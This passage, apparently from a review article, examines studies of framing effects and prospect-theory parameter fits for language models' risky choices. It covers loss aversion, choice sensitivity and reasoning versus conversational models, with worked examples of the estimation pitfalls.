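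This argument applies directly to advice. A user who writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not paying off may be expressing doubt, or implying that 40% is high for that kind of investment. A human adviser might reasonably take the hint, which would produce the one-sided pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. Their experiment can't show whether a model is inferring the user's doubts or merely reacting to negative words. A version of the basketball test could help. If both prompts stated the usual success rate for similar plans, a model that had been inferring that rate from the wording would no longer need to, and the difference in its advice should shrink. If the models are drawing useful inferences, canonicalisation also has a drawback, because it removes the hint along with the wording.

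The argument is weaker for choices between a sure option and a gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that both options in such a choice have the same frame. An explanation would have to show why describing both as gains gives the listener information that favours the sure option, and they know of no evidence that establishes this.

Another defence of these choices is that a person may have no settled preference. Someone can value both a guarantee that some people survive and a chance that everyone does, without having decided which matters more. Then neither choice is an error, even if it depends on the wording. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, also argues that framing effects point to adaptive judgement and not simply to irrationality. People disagree about whether the wording should matter. Among participants who answered both versions of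 the disease problem and switched, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another later agreed that the two versions deserve the same answer.

This can excuse each answer on its own, but it means accepting that wording determines which answer a person gives. It also fits poorly with how models answer when they have to pick a letter. GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in every gain-worded run, with or without cards, and a user could not tell from such an answer that the model had no settled preference.

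### Model tests that avoid the objection

Some of the evidence about models does not depend on how a reader interprets "200 people will be saved". In the card experiment, the Worst case card puts the sure option's worst outcome at 400 people not saved, or the equivalent loss in the other scenarios. A model that has read it has no reason to think that more than 400 might die. GPT-4o-mini opened this card in 95% of its four-card runs, yet it still gambled about two-thirds of the time under loss wording, with a gap of 66 points. The "at least" reading can't explain a gap of that size. (Two of Chandramouli and Gernand's eight paraphrases contain the word "exactly", but they report only the range of gaps across versions.)

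Problems about money are also less open to the objection that a sure amount may be read as a minimum. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that anyone reads the sure gains or losses in the 1979 money gambles that way. Those gambles include the pair that begins with a gift, in which three of the four largest models tested by Bini and colleagues switched their choice every time, although a risk-neutral agent could do the same without reducing its expected winnings.

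The clearest way to avoid both arguments is to ask a question with a right answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models simple numerical comparisons whose answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and found that comparative wording in the prompt pushed their mistakes in a particular direction. These answers are wrong whatever the model infers about the speaker. This is good evidence that wording can bias a model's reasoning, but the comparisons involve no gamble or attitude to risk, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the framing gap in choices is a mistake.

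*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) is a much larger test, but it gives weaker evidence of inconsistency. It put two versions of a voting problem to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each. The versions are logically equivalent, but one stresses the risk to the individual and the other stresses cooperation. Models chose option B in only 4.3% of answers to the individual version, compared with 68.8% for the cooperative one. However, the result of the vote depends on how many voters choose each option. A voter who expects the others to read the same prompt and be swayed by it therefore has a reason to vote differently in the two versions.

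*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) converted scenarios that had produced framing effects into purely mathematical problems and gave them to GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Both models calculated that the two options had equal expected value and reported indifference in 100% of cases, for both gains and losses. The mathematical versions left no room for an "at least" reading or a hint from the speaker, and the framing effect disappeared. But the conversion also removed emotive words such as "die" and prompted the models to calculate. The result therefore fits equally well with the view that the original wordings differed in meaning and the view that the models had been reacting to tone. Separating these explanations would require prompts that keep the ordinary language and describe both options completely, as DeKay did with people.

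## Fitting prospect theory to model choices

Besides counting how often a model's choices shift, researchers can fit prospect theory's value and weighting functions to those choices. The fit gives one number each for curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion, making it easy to compare models with people. The loss-aversion parameter, lambda, equals 1 when gains and losses count equally. Estimates of lambda in language models range from 0.01 to 6.32. Some of that range comes from the methods rather than the models, so the numbers are less reliable than they look.

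### From a list of choices to three parameters

Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of $100 or nothing. The researcher asks the agent to choose between this gamble and each of several sure amounts, such as $10, $20 and $30. If the agent prefers the gamble to $20 but prefers $30 to the gamble, its certainty equivalent lies between $20 and $30. Researchers usually estimate it as the midpoint, $25.

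That is only half the gamble's expected value, but one certainty equivalent can't show why. With a value function v(x) = x^α and a decision weight w for the 50% chance, it gives a single equation, 25^α = w × 100^α. Two quite different agents satisfy it:

- One has a curved value function (α = 0.5) and takes the probability at face value (w = 0.5), since √25 = 0.5 × √100.
- The other has a straight value function (α = 1) and underweights the probability (w = 0.25), since 25 = 0.25 × 100.

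A second gamble can distinguish the two agents. It pays either $100 or $36, with equal chances. The agent gets at least $36, so the weight applies only to the step from $36 to $100. The first agent values the gamble at √36 + 0.5 × (√100 − √36) = 8, the same as $64 for sure. The second values it at 36 + 0.25 × (100 − 36) = 52, the same as $52 for sure.

Measuring loss aversion requires a gamble that mixes a gain with a loss. Suppose the first agent accepts an even chance of losing $25 only if it could gain at least $100. If its curvature and weighting are the same for losses as for gains, then √100 = λ × √25, so λ is 2. A researcher who wrongly assumed a straight value function would get 4, so an error in the curvature also distorts the estimate of loss aversion.

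Because real answers are noisy, researchers use many more gambles than parameters and have a computer search for the parameter values that best match all the answers together.

### The first fits, in 2024

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, took their lists from a 2010 study of households in Vietnam. Both options in these lists are gambles. In the first list, the safer gamble pays 40 with a 30% chance and 10 otherwise. The riskier one pays 5 with a 90% chance and otherwise a prize that rises from 68 to 1,700 down the list. A risk-neutral agent switches to the riskier gamble when the prize reaches 150. Each switching point rules out some parameter values, and they used the midpoint of the remaining range. They ran each model 300 times.

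| | Exponent of the value function | Probability weighting (below 1, small chances count for too much) | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Human sample | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the models are generally risk averse and loss averse, as people are. But only seven questions involve losses, and they measure lambda coarsely. An agent with a linear value function that always picks the option it values more gives the same seven answers for any lambda between about 0.3 and 1.5, so the questions can't distinguish mild loss aversion from none. With Claude 3 Opus's curvature, the last two questions correspond to lambdas of about 4.8 and 9.2, and its average of 6.32 falls in this wide gap. The answers are good evidence that Claude strongly avoided losses in these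 questions, but they give only a rough estimate of how strongly.

*LLM economicus?* instead asked models to accept or reject seven sure amounts for each of 56 gambles. The answers had to be monotonic, so a model that accepted a sure $30 also had to accept $40. Without a single switching point, a certainty equivalent can't be estimated. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed this test in more than 80% of their answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro failed it, although Jia and colleagues had fitted parameters to the same model using a different list.

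GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both less risk averse about gains than people are, and neither distorted the probabilities of gains. For losses, GPT-4 was risk averse, while GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking and distorted probabilities more than people do. GPT-4 Turbo was also less reliable with losses and sometimes made riskier choices than its stated strategy implied, so some of its apparent risk seeking may be error. The fitted functions explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's certainty equivalents and 92% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but certainty equivalents mostly follow the size of the payoffs, so almost any sensible theory would fit them well.

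For gains, Jia and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo more risk averse than their human sample, while *LLM economicus?* found it less risk averse than people. The results may differ partly because the studies compared the model with different people. They may also differ because the prompts in *LLM economicus?* stated each gamble's expected value, which a model could simply compare with the sure amounts.

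*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* criticises the loss-aversion estimates in *LLM economicus?* as imprecise and suggests that the 56 gambles may have included none that mixed gains with losses, though *LLM economicus?* describes using mixed gambles too. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* also reports that GPT-4o often misread the size of the sure amounts when a gamble had a negative expected value. The study itself asked GPT-4o directly for the smallest gain, or the largest loss, that it would accept instead of the gamble. GPT-4o's answers were almost identical to the expected values, and its lambda was statistically indistinguishable from 1. The prompt told GPT-4o to think step by step, so it may have calculated and reported the expected values.

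### When the theory does not fit

Fitting prospect theory produces parameters for any set of choices, including random ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore checked the fit before interpreting the parameters in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, which they later revised. They asked seven models the 35 questions from the Vietnamese study, 256 times each. The five open models had to answer without reasoning. The researchers let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason, but told them in the prompt not to calculate expected values.

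Wang and colleagues required the fit to pass two tests. The predicted share of safer choices had to be within 0.20 of the actual share on average, and a pseudo-R², which measures improvement over random guessing, had to be at least 0.10.

| Model | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Passes both | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.09 | No | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.13 | Yes | 0.57 |
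| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.05 | 0.12 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.26 | 0.07 | No | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.23 | Yes | 1.21 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.12 | 0.21 | Yes | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes | 1.50 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models fit prospect theory better. The three largest do have the highest pseudo-R², but size doesn't predict fit consistently, since two models with 7 billion parameters pass and one with 14 billion fails. Loss aversion varies widely even among the models that pass. The estimates of 0.01 and 4.00 appear to be the limits of the range searched during fitting. An estimate at a limit usually means that the best value lies outside the range or that the choices barely constrain it, so GPT-5 Mini's 4.00 is not good evidence of strong loss aversion.

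The pseudo-R² also depends on how consistently a model answers each question. If a model chose one option 70% of the time on each question, a theory that predicted this perfectly would still score only 0.12. Qwen2.5 7B has this score, but its average error is the smallest of any model, so its low pseudo-R² probably reflects mixed answers more than a failure of the theory.

Wang and colleagues' formula also has no separate parameter for choice sensitivity (beta), which measures how reliably an agent picks the option it values more. The exponent of the value function therefore has to capture both choice sensitivity and the curvature of value. With prizes as high as 1,700, a linear value function would predict the same answer nearly every time on most questions. Fitting a model whose answers vary requires a lower exponent, which shrinks the differences in value. A risk-neutral model with noisy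 answers would then look risk averse, which may partly explain why all seven exponents fall between 0.43 and 0.60.

### Probabilities in words

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "almost certain". To estimate the probability a model assigned to each phrase, they had it choose between a numerical chance of winning $100 and a chance described by the phrase. They took the numerical chance at which the model chose each option half the time as its estimate for the phrase. An earlier set of phrases had failed because some choices did not change monotonically with the numerical chance, so there was no single switching point. Qwen2.5 7B even preferred a 15% chance of winning to one that the prompt called "extremely certain".

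When Wang and colleagues repeated the lottery questions with phrases in place of numbers, the exponent usually changed little, but lambda and the probability weighting changed more. Qwen2.5 32B's lambda was 1.21 with numbers and between 0.95 and 2.01 with phrases, depending on which options contained them. They take these changes as evidence that models' choices reveal different preferences when the same uncertainty is worded differently.

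The estimates are clearly unstable, but the results don't clearly show that the models' preferences are. In the condition where Qwen2.5 32B's lambda reached 2.01, the fit failed Wang and colleagues' own test, with an average error of 0.22. Some phrases were also a poor match for the numbers they replaced. For this model, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model's own value for the phrase was about 32% after Wang and colleagues adjusted each pair of chances to add up to 100%. Qwen2.5 7B's lambda jumped from 0.01 to 4.00 in a condition that left every question about losses unchanged. The exponent in that condition had fallen to 0.01, which makes every payoff worth almost the same, so lambda was meaningless.

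### Ratings of feelings

Marks and Vollberg found an asymmetry opposite to human loss aversion in models' ratings rather than their choices. Besides offering gambles, they asked nine models to rate how a win or loss of £0.20 to £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each outcome appeared in its own prompt, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Llama 3.1 70B did so only above about £2. People rate the two about equally in the same task.

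The models' choices did not follow these ratings. In Marks and Vollberg's fits, Gemini 3 Flash rated a £1 win at about +38 and a £12 loss at about −32. If it chose by those ratings, it would accept an even chance of winning £1 or losing £12, but it rarely took a gamble with a lower expected value than the sure option. In fits to choices that mixed gains with losses, lambda was between 1.03 and 1.19 for seven of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which is slight loss aversion if any. The others were GPT-4o mini, at 0.88, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 1.59. Llama 4 Maverick's lambda is the highest but also the least trustworthy, because the theory fitted its choices worse than an assumption that it gambles at the same rate every time.

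The model rates one outcome at a time on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, and gives up nothing by answering +50, whereas a choice forces it to weigh one outcome against another. When Marks and Vollberg had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rate all the outcomes in a single prompt, the ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts of money. The asymmetry vanished for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5.

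Marks and Vollberg also tested whether the ratings could predict choices when a model's earlier ratings were in its prompt. The amounts of money predicted GPT-5 nano's choices far better than the ratings did. For Kimi K2.5, the ratings did better than a single money-based fit to all 30 simulated participants together, but not better than separate money-based fits to each one. Marks and Vollberg point out that none of this is evidence that the models feel anything.

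### Loss aversion or choice sensitivity

Loss aversion can't be estimated from problems that contain only losses. Suppose a model chooses between losing £4 for sure and an even chance of losing £10, and take a straight value function and undistorted probabilities for simplicity. The sure loss is then better by λ × (5 − 4) = λ. Under the usual logistic rule, the log-odds of choosing it are

β × λ × (5 − 4) = βλ

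If the model takes the sure loss 88% of the time, βλ is 2. The model could be twice as sensitive to losses as to gains (λ = 2, β = 1), or it could have no loss aversion and choose more reliably (λ = 1, β = 2). More problems with only losses would not distinguish these cases, because λ multiplies every loss and so always appears together with β. In problems with only gains, λ doesn't appear at all.

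A mixed gamble can distinguish between the two explanations. When the choice is between a certain £0 and an even chance of winning £10 or losing £6, the log-odds of gambling are β × (5 − 3λ). The loss-averse model would gamble 27% of the time, and the other model would do so 98% of the time.

Adding mixed gambles doesn't fully solve the problem if the fit uses a single sensitivity, beta, for both gains and losses. A model that chooses more reliably between losses than between gains will then tend to get a higher lambda, even if it is not loss averse. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge this limitation in the fits that pooled all three types of choice.

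Almost perfectly reliable choices are also a problem, because they can make the estimate of lambda look more precise than it is. In a version of Marks and Vollberg's task about buying stocks, GPT-5 nano nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value and declined when the possible gain equalled the possible loss. The fit returned a lambda of 1.106, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.101 to 1.115, but any lambda slightly above 1 would produce the same choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't interpret lambda when the fitted theory predicts at least 98% of choices.

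Tak and colleagues used only mixed 50:50 gambles, which are the right kind for measuring loss aversion, and found lambdas of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. GPT-4o and most of Marks and Vollberg's models also showed weak or absent loss aversion, so this is the best-supported finding for models released since 2024.

### How loss averse people are

Whether a lambda near 1 differs from the human value depends on which human estimate is right. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) compares this with two lower estimates. A meta-analysis of 17 studies found 1.31. A reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data, restricted to lotteries that had gains and losses of equal size and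 appeared in no particular order, found 1.07, which was not significantly different from 1.

Studies of language models also use different human benchmarks. Jia and colleagues used 3.47 (standard deviation 3.92), and Wang and colleagues used 2.63. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the classic 2.25 and accepts a range from 2.0 to 2.5, which excludes all three meta-analytic estimates. It attributes the 2.25 to a sample of 300, although the 1992 estimate came from 25 students.

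The choice of human estimate can change whether a model appears more or less loss averse than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lambda of 1.19 is far below a human value of 1.96 but slightly above one of 1.07. Researchers who call a model's loss aversion "human-like" therefore need to name the human estimate they are using, and preferably give people the same gambles.

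## Unequal consistency between gains and losses

Some language models seem to choose reliably between gains and almost at random between losses. The main evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who fitted prospect theory to models' choices with separate choice sensitivities (beta) for gains and losses. On problems that stated the probabilities, GPT-4.1's estimated beta was 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses. Taken at face value, the second estimate means that GPT-4.1 chooses almost at random when every option is a loss, but a model that answers every loss question consistently could produce the same two estimates.

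### Three meanings of asymmetric consistency

A difference in consistency between gains and losses can mean that:

- the model's answers to the very same prompt vary more in one domain,
- its answers move more in one domain when the researcher paraphrases the problem or swaps the order of the options, or
- its answers are equally steady in both domains but show a different attitude to risk in each.

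Only the first is randomness in the strict sense. The reflection effect and the profile that *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* fitted to Qwen are examples of the last.

Repeating a prompt measures randomness directly. If a model picks one of two options with probability p, two of its answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The formula gives 1 for a model whose answer never varies and 0.5 for one that answers by coin toss. The table applies it to three invented models, all of which take the safer option in 90% of gain problems.

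| Invented model | Takes the safer loss when it comes first | Takes the safer loss when it comes second | Agreement for gains | Agreement for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random about losses | 50% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Swayed by option order among losses | 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cautious about gains, bold about losses | 10% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The model that chooses randomly on losses has an average agreement of 0.66 across gains and losses, the same as a model that picks its preferred option 78% of the time in both domains. The average hides the fact that only the second model gives fairly dependable answers about losses. Ge and colleagues' decisiveness score also averages over gains and losses, so it can hide the same difference.

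Pooling the two option orders creates a different problem, as it makes the model that is swayed by order look random. Both that model and the random one then take the safer loss half the time overall. If the order-swayed model takes the safer loss in shares p₁ and p₂ of choices under the two orders, pooling lowers the apparent agreement by (p₁ − p₂)²/2. Here that is 0.32, which reduces agreement from 0.82 to 0.50.

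### Twenty models and 360 people

Ge and colleagues presented their study at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested seven commercial models, seven open ones and six versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, taken from intermediate stages of its training. The commercial models all predate 2026. For comparison, 360 adults in the United States each answered six questions online.

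All the questions used just three pairs of options, such as 3,500 for sure or an 80% chance of 5,000. Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses.

Ge and colleagues also varied how the model learned about the options. A described prospect states the payoffs and their probabilities, while an outcome history lists the payoffs from 20 or 100 past draws, so the model has to work out how often each one occurs. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn about a gamble by experience rather than from a description. The researchers call their version the description–history gap because the model reads a list of outcomes instead of drawing them itself.

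Each pair and sign had one description and eight histories, which makes 54 questions, 48 of which use histories. With two option orders and three explanation styles, there were 324 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. Ge and colleagues' formulas weight all prompts equally, so a score over the full set mostly reflects how a model handles histories.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

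Ge and colleagues compared pairs of models by correlating, across prompts, the share of each model's answers that chose a given option. The commercial models fell into a reasoning group (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and a conversational group (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups.

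The reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were further away. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having picked problems where people are known to depart from expected-value maximisation.

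Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first, and neither switching between gains and losses nor asking for an explanation made them much less consistent. Conversational models were sensitive to option order, to whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and to requests for an explanation. People were closer to the reasoning models on option order and gain-loss consistency.

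The low gain-loss scores of conversational models need careful interpretation, because steady caution and a habit of picking the first option both lower the score.

The split looks robust to small changes. Ge and colleagues rewrote the opening line of the prompt in three ways for eight models. Correlations averaged 0.91 between pairs of reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one. The split also remained when they simulated 1,000 new sets of answers from the observed shares. The simulation accounts for chance variation in the answers, but all its data came from the same three pairs of options.

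Open models help explain the split because developers often release both a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the version trained for mathematical reasoning fell in the reasoning group and the ordinary version fell in the conversational group. Ge and colleagues conclude that this training is a key difference between the groups. Larger open models were generally closer than smaller ones to both people and the expected-value maximiser.

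Olmo 3 complicates the conclusion because its developers built the 7B conversational version from an early reasoning version, so the model had already had some reasoning training when its behaviour changed. Later stages of training made no systematic difference to either version. This suggests that reasoning training has an effect only if it still shapes how the model answers, perhaps because a model must work through the problem each time.

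### From descriptions to histories

All seven commercial models became more like people and less like an expected-value maximiser when given histories instead of descriptions. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Among open models, even most reasoning versions changed a lot. People, by contrast, became more like the expected-value maximiser.

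A history can change which option looks better. In the pair with payoffs of 100 and 96, the expected values are 33.00 and 32.64, so the options are nearly equal as described. In a random sample of 20 draws, the two averages typically differ by about 10, and the option with the lower expected value has the higher average nearly half the time. If Ge and colleagues had judged choices by the original probabilities, a model that correctly compared the averages would look irrational. They probably judged each history by its own payoffs, because the fitted theory predicts GPT-5.1's and DeepSeek-R1's choices almost perfectly on histories too (both correlations are 0.98).

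In that case, the better option was often more obvious in a history than in a description, at least to an agent that worked out the averages. This may be why people did better. It also suggests that conversational models did worse because they failed to work out the averages, rather than because the options were closer in value. The length of the histories is an unlikely cause, since even 100 payoffs take up only a small part of what these models can read. The commercial conversational models came closer to the expected-value maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20.

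Ge and colleagues warn that a benchmark that uses only stated probabilities may overstate how rational a model is. This matters because a model that advises on investments or medical treatments will often see past results instead of exact probabilities.

### Asking for an explanation

Most models chose more like an expected-value maximiser when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for only a letter. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation instead of one sentence often made their choices less like those of an expected-value maximiser. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, was further from an expected-value maximiser with either kind of explanation than with a letter alone.

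Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the conversational pattern, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think changed only when asked for mathematics.

Ge and colleagues suggest that a conversational model asked for mathematics may produce more words without better reasoning. The order of the reply could also matter, because the prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, and a model might choose first and then write a calculation to fit. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare explanations given before and after the choice, so the experiment can't show whether working through the numbers first would have helped.

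### Separate sensitivities for gains and losses

Choices among losses alone can't separate loss aversion from choice sensitivity, and none of the three pairs mixes gains with losses. Ge and colleagues therefore dropped lambda from their main analysis and gave each domain its own sensitivity. If V is the value of a prospect, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

β_gain × [V(A) − V(B)] when the payoffs are gains

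β_loss × [V(A) − V(B)] when the payoffs are losses

The exponent of the value function and the probability-weighting parameter are the same for gains and losses. Each parameter could take any value from 0.01 to 1,000 in the fit.

For example, if payoffs are scaled so that 5,000 becomes 1, a risk-neutral agent values an 80% chance of 5,000 at 0.8 and a sure 3,500 at 0.7. With a sensitivity of 27, the log-odds of gambling are 27 × 0.1 = 2.7, so the agent gambles 94% of the time. It gambles 67% of the time with a sensitivity of 7, and about 50% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.01.

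The sensitivities of different models cannot be compared directly, because the difference in value between two options depends on the other two parameters. The fit gave GPT-5.1 an exponent of 0.87 and a weighting of 0.81. With those parameters, the same two options differ in value by less than 0.01, so the model would need a sensitivity in the hundreds to choose one of them almost every time. The table gives the main estimates.

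| | Type | Gains, described | Losses, described | Gains, histories | Losses, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Conversational | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
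| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| People | | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-5.1 has high sensitivity in all four columns. On described prospects, three conversational models and the human sample have high or moderate sensitivity to gains and almost none to losses. The other conversational models don't show this pattern. On histories, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show the reverse, with sensitivity to losses but almost none to gains. Being more consistent about gains than losses is therefore not a general trait of conversational models, and GPT-4.1 shows it only on described prospects.

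Ge and colleagues also use the ratio of loss sensitivity to gain sensitivity as a stand-in for loss aversion. For GPT-4.1, the ratio is about 0.00005 on descriptions and 3,900 on histories. Neither is a believable measure of GPT-4.1's loss aversion.

### What a sensitivity of 0.01 can mean

The value 0.01 is the lowest the fit allowed. With payoffs scaled to a maximum of 1, it puts the predicted share in every loss question within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%. The fit returns this value whenever its formula can't predict the loss choices better than a coin toss, and random choice is only one possible reason for that.

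Another possible reason is that the formula assumes a perfect reflection effect. It uses the same exponent and weighting for gains and losses, so the value of a losing prospect is the negative of the value of the matching winning prospect. An agent that prefers the safer gain must then prefer the riskier loss.

Suppose a model instead takes the safer option 90% of the time for both gains and losses. Its answers are equally reliable in both domains, with an agreement of 0.82. The formula can't predict both preferences, so the best fit matches one domain and predicts 50% in the other. The error is the same whichever domain it matches, so small differences in the data would determine which sensitivity ends up at 0.01.

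This could explain why GPT-4.1's near-zero value moves from losses to gains when histories replace descriptions. It would also fit the low gain-loss consistency of conversational models.

Order effects could produce the same result. The formula has no term for an option's position, so it predicts that each option will be chosen equally often in either order. A model that always chooses the first option among losses, but has real preferences among gains, would get a loss sensitivity near zero even if it never changed its answer to a given prompt. The formula also has no term for explanation style. Conversational models are sensitive to both option order and explanation style, so some of the apparent randomness in the fit is probably a response to the prompt.

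The fitting error gives a rough idea of how random the choices could be. For GPT-4.1 on descriptions, the average squared error is 0.050. If gains and losses count equally and the predictions for gains were perfect, the loss shares would differ from 50% by about 32 percentage points (root mean square). That would allow an 80–20 preference in every loss question. On histories, the error is 0.106, which would allow gain choices as lopsided as 96–4. GPT-4.1 could therefore have had clear preferences in the domain where its sensitivity is 0.01, though the figures don't prove that it did.

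For people, the error on descriptions is only 0.004. By the same reasoning, their loss shares must have been within about 9 points of 50%, so the sample did split almost evenly. This also helps explain why people scored better than conversational models on gain-loss consistency, because a group that splits evenly on losses can't score below 0.5 on that measure, however it chooses among gains.

However, an even split doesn't show that any single person chose at random, because half of the participants could firmly prefer one option and half the other. Ge and colleagues treat the participants as a single population, so their fit can't separate disagreement between people from unreliability within each person.

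The human answers don't show that people are random about losses rather than strongly averse to them. In an additional analysis, Ge and colleagues fitted standard prospect theory, with lambda and a single sensitivity, and got the same squared error (0.004) as with two sensitivities. The single-sensitivity fit gave people a lambda of 66, which would be extreme loss aversion, and an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.87. Ge and colleagues favour the version with two sensitivities because its parameters are easier to tell apart.

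The 95% intervals that Ge and colleagues report add to the doubt. For people given described prospects, the intervals overlap widely, running from 7 to 379 for gains and from 0.01 to 189 for losses. For GPT-4.1, they don't overlap, running from 202 to 282 for gains and from 0.01 to 42 for losses. But the researchers calculated these intervals by simulating choices from the fitted formula, so the intervals are meaningful only if the formula is right.

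Some intervals are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's gain sensitivity has an interval from 832 to 832, probably because its choices are so regular that many large values fit equally well and the search stayed where it was. GPT-5.1's exponent of 0.87 indicates caution, but its interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which indicates risk seeking. An exponent of 0.87 with a weighting of 0.81 predicts the expected-value choice in all three pairs, and so does an exponent of 1.33 with a weighting of 1.16, so three pairs are too few to tell agents with these parameters apart.

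For described prospects, the fit effectively uses four parameters to explain six shares, three for gains and three for losses. Collecting more answers to the same questions wouldn't solve this, because there would still be only six shares. Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on broad comparisons instead of exact parameter values, and they list testing more prospects as future work.

Other studies offer some support for the idea that losses make models less consistent. Chandramouli and Gernand found that models' choices varied mostly under loss wording, and *LLM economicus?* found GPT-4 Turbo less reliable with losses. Neither study isolates repeated answers to one prompt, so the evidence that models' answers to the same prompt vary more for losses remains weak. The evidence that reasoning and conversational models differ is much stronger, because the difference appears in the raw choices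 and in several model families.

### Measuring the difference directly

A cleaner test would vary the sure amount. The researcher could offer an 80% chance of gaining 5,000 against sure gains from 2,500 to 5,000 in small steps, then do the same with losses. The researcher would need to repeat each prompt many times in separate conversations, with the options in both orders and with several paraphrases.

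Plotting how often the model chooses the gamble against the sure amount would give a curve for each condition. The sure amount at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's certainty equivalent, which shows its attitude to risk. The curve's steepness shows how reliably the model picks the option it prefers. The gaps between curves for different presentation orders and paraphrases would measure the effects of order and wording.

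These possibilities are easy to confuse when a test uses only one sure amount. A model that gambles half the time when the alternative is a sure gain of 3,500 may be choosing at random, or it may be highly reliable and value the gamble at exactly 3,500. If the sure gain were raised to 4,500, the random model would still gamble half the time, while the reliable one would almost always take the sure gain.

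Researchers should also report how often repeated answers agree, separately for gains and losses. With few repetitions, estimating this agreement as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the observed share of one answer, gives a figure that is too high on average. Counting the pairs of answers that agree avoids this bias. If ten answers split 7–3, for example, the formula gives 0.58, while counting pairs gives 24 out of 45, or 0.53.

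Any fit to the data should allow different exponents and weightings for gains and losses, as the Qwen fit in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* did. A shared exponent may be harmless for some models, since Marks and Vollberg found that the curvatures for gains and losses differed by at most 0.08. But a researcher needs to check whether it is harmless before treating a low loss sensitivity as randomness.

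For a fair comparison, each person would also have to answer the same questions more than once. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) did this in two experiments in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. Participants' choices became more consistent with repetition but no closer to expected value, and keeping the questions in the same order did not affect consistency. Variation in a person's answers therefore seems to come mostly from the person, not the question order.

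Repeating a question is of limited use with language models because every new conversation starts afresh. The forum post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* points out that a model may sample different ways of responding, each coherent even if the pooled answers are not. A 50–50 split on one loss question could then come from a mixture of cautious and bold conversations. To test this, a researcher would have to ask several loss questions in each conversation and check whether the answers within it are consistently cautious or consistently bold.

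## Where the effects come from and what changes them

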